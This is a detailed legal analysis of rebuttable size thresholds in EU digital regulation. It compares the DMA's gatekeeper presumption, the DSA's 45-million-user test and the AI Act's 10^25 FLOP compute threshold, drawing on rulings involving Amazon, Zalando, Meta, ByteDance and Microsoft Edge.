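# Rebuttable size thresholds in EU digital law: from the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act to the AI Act's compute threshold

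## What a size presumption is and how users are counted

The European Union regulates the largest digital companies and products more strictly than the rest, and three of its recent laws use numerical thresholds to identify them. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 is about competition and covers "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), also from 2022, deals with illegal and harmful content. Its heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms (VLOPs), which have at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU. The AI Act of 2024 has a top tier for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products. The threshold for that tier is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the computation used to train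 a model.

Under the DMA and the AI Act, crossing the size threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. This means that once someone shows a stated fact, the law treats a conclusion as true unless the affected company disproves it or casts enough doubt on it. Under the DSA, the conclusion follows from crossing the threshold, with no presumption to rebut.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies all three laws to the companies near the line. Its main tool is designation, a formal decision that places a company, service or model in the regulated class. A company that objects can ask the General Court to annul the decision. The losing side then has two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice, which looks only at points of law. (The two courts together form an institution that is also called the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

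### The parts of the device

The DMA has the fullest version of the size presumption. It was drafted to address power over a market, so Article 3(1) sets three requirements for a gatekeeper: a significant impact on the EU's internal market, a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, and an entrenched and durable position. Core platform services are the types of service listed in the act, such as social networks, app stores and messaging services. An "important gateway" can't be measured directly, so Article 3(2) pairs each requirement with a measurable threshold. As the General Court of the European Union set out in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the threshold for the gateway requirement is 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year. The threshold for the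 durability requirement is reaching those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A measurable fact therefore leads to a presumed conclusion. The company must do its own counting and notify the Commission. With its notification, it may rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, it does not meet the requirements despite the numbers. The company bears the burden of proof (the job of supplying the evidence), and the standard of proof (how strong that evidence must be) is high. The Commission can also designate a company below the threshold after a longer inquiry called a market investigation. It can open the same kind of inquiry when a rebuttal is strong enough.

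EU digital law uses size thresholds mostly because assessing directly whether a company is powerful or dangerous takes too long. When the Commission drafted the DSA, it considered "qualitative" criteria about a platform's effect on society and the economy. It dropped them because case-by-case assessment could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and costlier, as the General Court recounted in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). A number also lets a company work out in advance whether it meets the threshold. The company also holds the evidence. Meta supplied the user data on which the Commission relied against it, and when the Commission asked for a finer breakdown of how people opened Messenger, Meta answered that it had no such data.

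Judging by the dates in these two cases, a chance to rebut adds very little delay if the rebuttal fails. Amazon published its user number on 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated its store on 25 April, 67 days later. Meta filed its DMA notification, including its rebuttal arguments, on 3 July 2023, and the Commission designated it on 5 September, 64 days later. The delay is longer when an argument passes the first screen, because the Commission then opens a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months.

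A numerical threshold will wrongly include some services and miss others. The DMA thresholds caught Gmail and Outlook, and the Commission then accepted arguments that rebutted the presumption for both. Wrongful omissions are harder to see. Amazon pointed out that a platform can reach a large part of one country's population and stay far below 45 million recipients. Even if every person in Denmark used a service daily, it would have only about six million. The General Court replied that such a platform is less likely to create risks at EU level, which answers the legal complaint but not the concern about risks within a single country.

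### The three laws compared

| | DMA (Arts. 3 and 4) | DSA (Arts. 24 and 33) | AI Act (Arts. 51 and 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact measured | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same core platform service in at least three member states; plus 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users, in each of the last three years | 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, averaged over six months | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute |
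| What is presumed | Significant impact, important gateway, entrenched and durable position | Nothing; the number is the test | High-impact capabilities |
| Who notifies, and when | The company, within two months of meeting the thresholds; the Commission then has 45 working days to designate | The provider publishes its count at least every six months | The provider, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will |
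| Rebuttal | Yes, with the notification | No | Yes, with the notification |
| How status ends | The Commission changes or repeals the designation after a substantial change in the facts, and reviews it at least every three years | The count stays below 45 million for an uninterrupted year | For a model that the Commission has designated, the provider can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest |

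The AI Act itself classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Unlike the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the AI Act requires no designation decision.

The DSA column has no entry for rebuttal because a platform can dispute its user count but cannot avoid designation by arguing that it is harmless.

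### Amazon and the bare number

Amazon did not dispute its user count. It argued that Article 33(1) of the DSA, which sets the 45 million user threshold, was unlawful as applied to online marketplaces because it breached the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property, equal treatment and other rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Amazon said, in effect, that shops do not influence elections and that counterfeit or dangerous goods turn up mainly on small marketplaces. It also argued that the legislature could at least have made the threshold a rebuttable presumption, as it had in the DMA.

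The General Court accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, because they can be expensive and affect how a company organises itself. But the EU legislature has broad discretion in this field, and a court will intervene only where a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The court rejected Amazon's less restrictive alternatives, a qualitative test or a presumption, because neither Amazon nor the German retail association supporting it disputed that these would have taken the Commission longer and cost it more. Slower designation would delay the duties and use up resources that the Commission needs for supervision.

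The court found that a large marketplace whose checks have been effective so far could still expose a great many people to illegal content in future, for as long as it stays above 45 million users. On this view, size is itself the risk, or close to it, and good behaviour is relevant to how a platform meets its duties.

The ruling offers only limited support for the 45 million threshold. The court found no manifest error in choosing that number, which the DSA's preamble explains as 10% of the EU's population. It did not find that the danger starts at 45 million users, and nobody had to prove that it does. According to SpaceDaily, Amazon said it intended to appeal.

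### Zalando: 83 million or 30 million

Since a platform cannot argue that it is harmless, it can contest only the user count. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, had a stronger case on the count than most. It sells its own stock and, through its Partner Programme, other sellers' goods on the same site. Only the Partner Programme makes the site an "online platform" under the DSA, because Zalando stores and spreads other parties' information only in that programme.

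The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people a month. Zalando claimed about 30 million for the Partner Programme, which would have kept it well below the threshold. The law firm A&L Goodbody's analysis, *Zalando v Commission* (2025), puts the estimate at roughly 31 million and explains that Zalando based it on the value of the goods its partners sold.

The General Court rejected Zalando's sales-based count in September 2025 (Case T-348/23). Under the DSA, an active recipient is anyone who sees information the platform hosts. Someone who looks at a partner's shoes but buys one of Zalando's own coats therefore counts, although partner sales figures would miss them. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, a 2025 press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how the site handled products sold by both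 Zalando and a partner. It showed a single page with the same pictures and text, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Because Zalando could not say which of its 83 million visitors had seen partner listings, the Commission could deem all of them to have seen some.

The court let the total of 83 million users stand because Zalando had no reliable way of subtracting from it, not because it found that all of them had looked at partner listings. A&L Goodbody note that the company remained free to count only the visitors exposed to those listings if it could find a reliable way to do so. This works very much like a rebuttable presumption, although the law does not officially contain one. To get below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million of its monthly visitors never saw a partner's product. That would be hard on a site that mixes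 its own products with its partners' so thoroughly, and I suspect few retailers keep the necessary records.

Garot explains in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* how broadly the court defined active recipients. A provider must count people even if they never registered, never bought anything, refused cookies or used an app to reach the service. It must try not to count the same person twice, but it may not track people to do this. It should remove bots where possible and may ignore accidental visits. The minimum time for a visit to count can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service.

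The court knew that such loose rules would lead some platforms to count too many people. It considered this harmless for designation, which depends only on whether a platform is above or below the threshold, and it worried more about undercounts. That is reasonable for a platform that exceeds 45 million users on any method. But Zalando was above the threshold on one method and below it on the other, so the overcount, if it was one, determined whether it was designated.

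### The missing counting method

When Zalando first sued, its chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained that the Commission had designated it "on the basis of visitors" and other companies "on the basis of users", as Pinsent Masons reported. His complaint has some merit. The DMA has an annex that defines an active user for each kind of service, whereas the DSA has a recital and some Commission guidance from early 2023, and each provider picks its own method. A&L Goodbody observe that two platforms' published counts are therefore not necessarily comparable.

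The Commission could fill this gap with a delegated act, a measure that supplements non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative vote. Its original DSA proposal would have required it to adopt one for designation. The final text makes this optional ("may"), and the Commission had not adopted one when it made its first designations. In *Zalando* the General Court held that the gap did not make the rules too uncertain to apply. A&L Goodbody concluded on 9 September 2025 that the ruling arguably reduced the pressure on the Commission to set out a method in writing.

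Very large online platforms pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee in proportion to their number of recipients. For the 2023 fee, the Commission estimated those numbers by one common method, using data from outside firms, and set out the method in the individual fee decisions. Meta and TikTok sued, and the General Court annulled the decisions in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) and the parallel Meta case. It held that the Commission could use outside estimates but should have laid down the method in a delegated act. The court kept the fees in force for the time being and, according to Garot, gave the Commission a year to adopt the delegated act.

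Garot reads the rulings as requiring a single counting method for every purpose in the DSA, including designation, because the court called the count a concept that "must be understood uniformly and consistently throughout the DSA". The annulments concern only fees, which rise with the number of recipients, so an overcount costs the provider money. Still, it is hard to see how the Commission could adopt one definition for fees and keep a vaguer one for the designation that leads to them.

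These rulings are not final. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Case C-724/25 P), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Brandstätter (2025), in *Zalando to argue EU court used 'flawed definition' in DSA ruling*, expected the company to challenge the definition of a user and the court's handling of the burden of proof. If the Court of Justice shifts that burden, the count of 83 million users will no longer stand. The Commission has also appealed against both fee rulings.

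### Meta: Messenger stays, Marketplace goes

A written method settles some arguments. Meta told the Commission that Messenger was just Facebook's chat function, and that the Commission should count only people who used it separately from the social network, to avoid counting the same people twice. This mattered because between 80% and 100% of Messenger's monthly users in 2022 also used other parts of Facebook.

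The General Court relied on the annex, under which an active end user of a messaging service is anyone who starts or joins a communication through it at least once in the month. One person can be an active user of several services, and a company must treat services from different categories as distinct even when it offers them together. The overlap with Facebook was therefore irrelevant. Meta also objected that the count of business users rested on a single week in 2020, but it had supplied that data itself, had extrapolated it to 2022 at the Commission's request, and had offered nothing better. The public version of the judgment redacts the resulting figure, but it is in the millions against a threshold of 10,000, so even a tenfold error would not have changed the outcome.

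Meta said that Marketplace, Facebook's section for classified adverts, was for private individuals. To identify business users, the Commission used Meta's internal definition of a "power seller", a user in the EU with at least 28 listings in at least one month of the year, at least 80% of them in one category. Marketplace had more than 100,000 power sellers in each year from 2020 to 2022, over ten times the threshold of 10,000 business users.

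On 31 July 2023, after submitting its notification, Meta capped users at 20 listings a month in each category of items, and at 5 for vehicles, car parts and property. Both caps were below the Commission's threshold of 28 for business users, so by that measure Marketplace no longer had any, as Meta told the Commission on 3 August. In its designation decision of 5 September, the Commission nevertheless described the caps as "future limitations" and relied on the figures for 2020 to 2022.

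The General Court annulled this part of the decision in June 2026 on two grounds. First, the three-year look-back applies only to the user thresholds. The Commission had to decide separately whether Marketplace was an online intermediation service, meaning one that lets businesses offer goods to consumers, based on the facts at the date of the decision. Second, the Commission had not explained how Marketplace still met that definition after the caps. It made a reasonable argument in court, that a user could still post 240 listings a year in one category, but had not included this in the decision.

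The court found only that the Commission had used the wrong dates and given inadequate reasons, not that businesses had left Marketplace. A better-argued decision might have survived, so the judgment does not go as far as a Meta spokesperson claimed in telling RTÉ that it "confirms that it should not have been designated in the first place". The look-back stops companies from escaping the thresholds with a last-minute drop in users, but the ruling still gives them a late way to avoid designation, because the Commission must take into account a redesign that changes what the service is, right up to the day of its decision.

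By then the Commission had already repealed Marketplace's designation, in April 2025, after Meta took further steps against business sellers and their number fell below 10,000. RTÉ called the annulment "largely academic" for that reason. But the annulment, unlike the repeal, removes the designation from the start, and Meta had been under the DMA's duties for Marketplace since March 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *The Chicken or Egg Dilemma* raises the possibility that Meta will now sue the EU for damages. Meta said it was considering its options on Messenger.

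## Rebutting the gatekeeper presumption under the Digital Markets Act

Under Article 3(5) of the DMA, a company that wants to rebut the gatekeeper presumption must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", the presumption is wrong because of the circumstances in which its service operates. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, made many arguments and lost. Apple and Microsoft have won several times, mostly by showing that their services are much smaller than their rivals'.

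### The procedure and the excluded arguments

A 2023 implementing regulation requires the company to state which of the three gatekeeper requirements (impact, gateway or durability) each argument in its notification concerns, and to explain why the service fails that requirement despite meeting the matching threshold. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can reject them and designate the company at once. If they do, it may open a market investigation before deciding.

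Article 3(5) describes only those two outcomes. The Commission has also accepted some rebuttals outright, finding that the arguments "clearly and comprehensively" showed that the service did not meet a requirement. That phrase comes from the Commission's decisions, not the DMA.

Under the DMA's preamble, a company may not rebut the presumption by arguing about market definition (which products compete with each other, and where) or by arguing that its conduct brings efficiencies. Both arguments are common in competition cases and take a long time to settle. Any other argument must relate directly to the thresholds.

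The General Court of the European Union read these exclusions narrowly in its *Judgment of the General Court* (2024) on ByteDance's designation (*Bytedance v Commission*, Case T-1077/23). It held that arguments need not be expressed in figures and that the preamble's list of acceptable evidence is only illustrative. For the durability requirement, the list mentions only the number of years above the user thresholds. Since that is the durability threshold itself, a closed list would have made the presumption impossible to rebut.

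ByteDance also argued that the DMA should help challengers compete with established platforms and that compliance costs would hold TikTok back. The court agreed that the Commission could disregard this policy argument, because general claims about the law's aims do not rebut any particular presumption.

### A "high degree of plausibility"

ByteDance accepted that TikTok met every threshold, including the one for monthly end users in the EU, where its 125 million in 2022 was almost three times the required number. The case was therefore about ByteDance's rebuttal and how strong it had to be.

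ByteDance argued that "doubts" or prima facie evidence should be enough to require the Commission to investigate. The court disagreed (paragraphs 70 and 71). Relying on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", it held that a company's arguments must show, "with a high degree of plausibility", that the presumption is called into question. The Commission had asked ByteDance for "convincing" evidence, and the court said that this standard would be too high if it required a company to rebut the presumption once and for all at this stage.

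### ByteDance's arguments and the court's answers

ByteDance tried to rebut the presumption by pointing to its low turnover in the EU. It met the impact threshold only through its global market value, which was above €75 billion and came mainly from China. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion in each of the three years, and TikTok's EU revenue was under 5% of the group's worldwide total. The court replied that the turnover and market value thresholds are alternatives, so missing one is not enough on its own to rebut the presumption. It reasoned that ByteDance could spend money earned in China on expanding in Europe. If cultural or regulatory barriers prevented that, ByteDance had to prove it, and TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested that they did not.

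ByteDance argued that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no ecosystem, meaning a set of connected services that makes it harder for users to leave. The court accepted that an ecosystem is relevant but held that a service can be an important gateway without one. ByteDance also offered no support for its claim, although it was best placed to explain how its own services were connected.

ByteDance argued that people who also use rival services, or "multi-home", are not locked in. By its figures, about 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% used Facebook, while only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's used TikTok. The court pointed out that on all the networks in ByteDance's data, more than 65% of users also used two other platforms. If multi-homing were decisive, virtually no social network could be a gatekeeper, yet the DMA lists social networks among its core platform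 services. The figures also did not show how much time people spent on each network, and young people in particular spent more time on TikTok than elsewhere. Businesses could reach people on TikTok only by having a TikTok account.

TikTok was about half the size of either Facebook or Instagram. The court did not consider that small, especially for a service that had launched in the EU in its current form only in August 2018.

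ByteDance argued that its advertising revenue and its business users' engagement were minimal. The court found that the engagement figures covered only formally registered business accounts, a small proportion of the total, and included no information about businesses that reach customers without paying for adverts.

ByteDance argued that TikTok's position was not entrenched because advertisers and users had left and two imitations, Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts, had grown rapidly. The court answered that new arrivals had at least made up for the departures and that a position can be entrenched without being unassailable. It gave little weight to Reels and Shorts because their owners are also gatekeepers, and the DMA is mainly about whether companies that are not gatekeepers can compete.

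The court relied heavily on TikTok's growth in these answers, but that growth is weaker evidence of entrenchment than the court took it to be. TikTok reached half the size of Facebook in about four years, which is also evidence that newcomers can break into social networking. The court correctly said that a challenger can become a gatekeeper, but it is hard to see what a fast-growing company could file to show that it has not yet become one.

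The Commission wrongly treated ByteDance's EU turnover and advertising figures as irrelevant. It also infringed the company's right to be heard by finding that it had an ecosystem without first giving it a chance to respond. These errors did not change the result, because ByteDance's evidence would have fallen short anyway. Since the company bears the burden of rebutting the presumption, an error by the Commission does not always lead to annulment. The Commission bore the burden on the issue that led to the Facebook Marketplace annulment, which was whether the service belonged to a regulated category.

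The court also refused to consider two pieces of evidence because ByteDance raised them too late. ByteDance claimed that TikTok had only 5% to 10% of the combined users of nine online platforms, but it had not given the Commission that figure. It also presented a chart about competitors. Some of the chart's data had been in the notification, but ByteDance had submitted that data under the gateway requirement and now wanted to use it to dispute the durability of its position.

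### The appeal and the Biondi opinion

ByteDance appealed (Case C-627/24 P), and the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026 in its Grand Chamber, a large panel for important cases. According to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026), it was the first gatekeeper appeal to reach that stage. Courthouse News reported that ByteDance's lawyers argued that a law meant for entrenched companies was being applied to their challengers. The Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was a reason to apply the law, which was meant to stop platforms before they became untouchable.

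Advocate General Andrea Biondi delivered his opinion on 15 October 2026. An advocate general's opinion advises the court but does not bind it. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion. Biondi proposes dismissing the appeal and keeps the "high degree of plausibility" test. He writes that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The court had asked him about only part of the appeal, so his opinion does not address several of ByteDance's points. As of 5 December 2026, the Court of Justice had not given judgment.

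He disagrees with the General Court on two points. He calls its use of the word "exceptionally" "unfortunate", and the text of Article 3(5) gives this criticism some support. There, the word describes the unusual case of a service that meets the thresholds without being a gatekeeper, whereas the General Court used it to help explain how strong the proof must be. A company should not need stronger evidence merely because its situation is rare.

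The other departure has more practical effect. Article 3(5) says that the Commission "may" open a market investigation when the arguments are strong enough, but Biondi reads it to mean that the Commission "cannot reject those arguments without opening a market investigation". If the Court of Justice agrees, the Commission will have to either open an investigation or accept the arguments whenever a company passes the test.

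### Schrepel's criticism and the case for speed

Schrepel, who writes about competition law, compares the test with Article 102 of the EU treaty, which bans the abuse of a dominant position. Under Article 102, the authority must prove the infringement. A very large market share is evidence of dominance, but the company can rebut it under the ordinary rules of evidence and may give the General Court new evidence that it never gave the Commission. Under the DMA, the company bears the burden of proof, must meet a higher standard and must file everything with its notification. Schrepel calls this "the inverse of Article 102". He also searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it in only one, the ByteDance ruling.

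He objects to the design of the law, but does not say that Biondi misread it. His objection fits his earlier argument, made with Godefroy de Boiscuillé, that the DMA achieves the results of competition law with less evidence.

The General Court held that the competition and state aid cases ByteDance cited on late evidence did not apply, because the DMA's strict rules on rebuttal are part of a system designed for quick designation. The legislature adopted the DMA partly because competition enforcement comes after the conduct and requires a long inquiry into complicated facts. The stakes also differ, since an Article 102 decision finds that a company broke the law, while a designation only imposes duties for the future.

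Speed is a good reason for the rule on timing. If companies could save their best evidence for court, the Commission would keep making decisions on incomplete files. Speed is a weaker reason for the high standard of proof, because a lower standard would mostly lead to more market investigations, which take about five months. The investigation into iMessage, Apple's messaging service, ran from 5 September 2023 to 12 February 2024. The Commission sent questionnaires to 117 businesses that used Apple's Messages for Business, 35 messaging providers, 26 other communications companies and four small-business associations. Still, five months is short compared with the time it takes to contest a designation. ByteDance has been a gatekeeper for more than three years and is still waiting for a final ruling.

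### The rebuttals that worked

The table covers successful rebuttals from three rounds of Commission decisions, in September 2023, February 2024 and February 2026. In every case the Commission accepted that the service was not an important gateway.

| Service | Company | How the Commission accepted the rebuttal | Evidence of limited importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Alphabet | At once, September 2023 | |
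| Outlook.com | Microsoft | At once, September 2023 | |
| Samsung's browser | Samsung | At once, September 2023 | |
| iMessage | Apple | After an investigation, February 2024 | Main messaging service of 2.5% of people in the EU, against 61.3% for WhatsApp |
| Bing | Microsoft | After an investigation, February 2024 | 3.6% of online search; 25 times smaller than Google Search |
| Edge | Microsoft | After an investigation, February 2024 | 5.8% of browser use; ten times smaller than Chrome |
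| Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | After an investigation, February 2024 | |
| Apple Ads | Apple | At once, February 2026 | Very limited scale in EU online advertising |
| Apple Maps | Apple | At once, February 2026 | Relatively low overall use in the EU |

Successful rebuttals have not been rare, although they are supposed to happen "exceptionally". The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts 23 services under supervision at the end of 2025, so there has been at least one successful rebuttal for every three supervised services. The thresholds measure absolute size, and a default app on a popular phone or computer can pass 45 million users but matter little to businesses.

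These companies won by arguing about one service at a time and comparing it with others of the same kind. None won by denying its impact on the internal market or the durability of its position, which would have been hopeless for Apple or Microsoft. The European Commission's *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) gives limited scale and low use as reasons. The Commission made that decision 70 days after Apple's notification.

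The fullest reasoning is in the European Commission's *Case DMA.100022 Apple* (2024), the decision on iMessage. Apple filed surveys by telecoms and competition regulators with its notification and added more during the investigation. The Commission checked them against usage data from Apple and Meta. Even among people with Apple devices, WhatsApp had more monthly users in the EU than iMessage, and those who used WhatsApp or Messenger sent several times more messages per person. The Commission disregarded one survey, from Luxembourg, after learning that iMessage was not among the possible answers. It also gave no weight to Apple's claim that iMessage was not designed for businesses, and looked instead at how many businesses used it.

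Microsoft's rebuttal for Edge has also survived a court challenge. Opera, a rival browser company, wanted Edge designated because Microsoft would then have had to show its users a menu of other browsers. The General Court of the European Union announced on 2 September that Opera had lost (*The General Court upholds the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026), Opera argued that comparing Edge's share of use with Chrome's amounted to defining a market. The court disagreed because the Commission had never decided which products or regions formed a market. The court also held that a high number of users does not outweigh other evidence.

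Opera's better argument was that Microsoft pushes Edge on people. Edge comes with Windows, opens links by default and has shown messages discouraging users from downloading a rival browser. The court accepted all of this but asked what Microsoft had gained from it. On Windows computers, Edge still had only 20% to 30% of browsing time, against 50% to 60% for Chrome. In both this case and the ByteDance ruling, the judges gave more weight to results than to the advantages that might have produced them. ByteDance's rapid growth counted against it even though it lacked a comparable ecosystem.

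The court also accepted an argument unrelated to size, that Microsoft has limited control over how websites work in Edge. Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine managed by the Chromium project, and Microsoft needs that project's approval to change Blink itself. It is unclear how much this argument would have helped a more popular browser, because Edge's low use was already a strong reason not to designate it.

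ByteDance's late figure of 5% to 10% is not comparable to Edge's 5.8%, because ByteDance had added up the users of nine platforms, including YouTube, which the Commission classes as a video-sharing service. Many people use several of the nine, so even a very popular network would have a modest share of the total. TikTok was half the size of the biggest social networks, while Edge was a tenth of the size of Chrome. These cases give little guidance to companies whose services fall between a tenth and half the size of their largest rivals.

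A successful rebuttal does not permanently remove a service from the DMA. The Commission continued to classify iMessage as a core platform service after deciding not to designate it, as the General Court recorded in *Apple Inc v European Commission* (2026). The court held Apple's challenges to that classification inadmissible, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026). The Commission has also said it will keep monitoring Apple Ads and Apple Maps for substantial changes. Competitors can also go to court, and the Commission failed to have Opera's case dismissed for lack of standing.

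## Counting compute and contesting systemic-risk status under the AI Act

Under the DMA and the DSA, companies count people, who may use several services at once or refuse the cookies that would identify them. Under the AI Act, the provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name) counts arithmetic operations. Providers plan and pay for these operations, so they should have much better records of them than Zalando had of its visitors.

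### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For many models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

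Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

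The second result depends on counting only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Putting the total into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the total, but they give the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

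A provider can also calculate compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true amount may therefore be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, that provider need not notify the Commission yet, but it must keep monitoring its compute. For estimates between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the permitted error could put the true amount on the other side of the 10^25 threshold. The presumption depends on the true amount,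 so an honest underestimate may not fully protect a provider.

### What goes into the total

Both worked examples cover only the main training run, but the threshold applies to cumulative compute. The Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on more specific material). If a provider generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it builds on an existing model's weights (the learned values of its parameters), it must also count the compute used to produce them.

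Providers can leave out the compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that yielded only knowledge, and for generating publicly accessible synthetic data. When they distil a larger "parent" model, which means training a smaller model to imitate it, they can also leave out the compute used to train the parent. But if they use the parent to generate private training text for the smaller model, the compute for that does count.

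The Commission treats everything from the start of the main training run as part of one model's life, including any training the same provider does after release. A model that enters the market at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP later. A provider might dispute counting training done after release, because the Act's preamble describes cumulative compute as covering work done "prior to deployment".

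The Commission regards a company that adapts another provider's model as the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, and that model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company modifying a very large model can therefore face a limit several times lower because the original provider did not disclose its compute. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed these limits for now.

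When a modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the limit, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities, and that version's provider must notify the Commission. Article 51(2) contains no such presumption for modified models, but this will rarely matter because the new version's total compute includes the original's.

### Arguing about a model that does not exist yet

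The two-week period for notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) can start before training does. Because providers reserve computing capacity well in advance, the Commission wants them to estimate total training compute before the main run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The provider must also include any arguments against systemic-risk status, so it may have to describe the capabilities of a model it has not yet trained.

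The Commission therefore accepts forecasts. A provider should submit actual or predicted benchmark results, and it can base predictions on scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, expected tool use, and input and output types. It will also consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25.

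The Commission judges a model's capabilities against those of the most advanced models, whose level it says will rise over time. But it makes the comparison as of the notification. If a provider notifies at the start of a six-month training run, rivals may release much better models before the run ends, and it isn't obvious that the Commission would count those models in the provider's favour.

The Commission will not accept an argument that safeguards make a highly capable model safe. Amazon got a similar answer when it pointed to its checks on sellers. Under the AI Act, however, this exclusion appears only in the guidelines, which do not bind the courts. A provider could argue that a model's training to refuse dangerous requests is one of the "specific characteristics" that Article 52(2) allows providers to rely on. The Commission's position is stronger, because providers of systemic-risk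 models must reduce risks, and a safeguard that took a model out of the class would also end the duty to maintain that safeguard. Filtering the training data is a harder case, because this safeguard can prevent a capability from developing, and the Commission lists data curation among the evidence it wants to see.

### Who bears the cost of delay

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision, whereas the DMA gives the Commission 45 working days to designate. The Commission's procedural rules for the AI Act, adopted in July 2026 as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, cover only model evaluations and fines. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, but one contesting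 its status has no guaranteed minimum time to respond.

Filing arguments does not suspend the model's systemic-risk status or the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms that status. If it accepts them, the provider is free of the extra duties only from the day it hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its acceptance. The Commission can also designate the model on other criteria.

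Under the DMA, by contrast, Meta had no gatekeeper duties for Marketplace while the Commission considered its rebuttal, or for six months after designation. Delay therefore helps the company under the DMA but hurts it under the AI Act. This difference weakens the main justification for a demanding standard of proof under the AI Act. The General Court defended the DMA's strict rebuttal rules partly because they allow quick designation, but a slow and careful review under the AI Act leaves no gap in protection.

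### "Demonstrate" or "call into question"

Article 52(2) of the AI Act copies much of its language from Article 3(5) of the DMA, including "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally". But a company under the DMA need only "manifestly call into question" the presumption, because a market investigation can resolve the remaining questions.

The AI Act has no such second stage. Under Article 52(3), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk. On its face, this requires a provider to prove its case in its first filing, whereas a DMA company would only have to justify further examination.

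The Commission's guidelines appear to soften this. When a provider disputes that its model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission will assess whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a phrase also used in the DMA. Since the Commission can only accept or reject arguments under the AI Act, it ought to accept those that pass this test.

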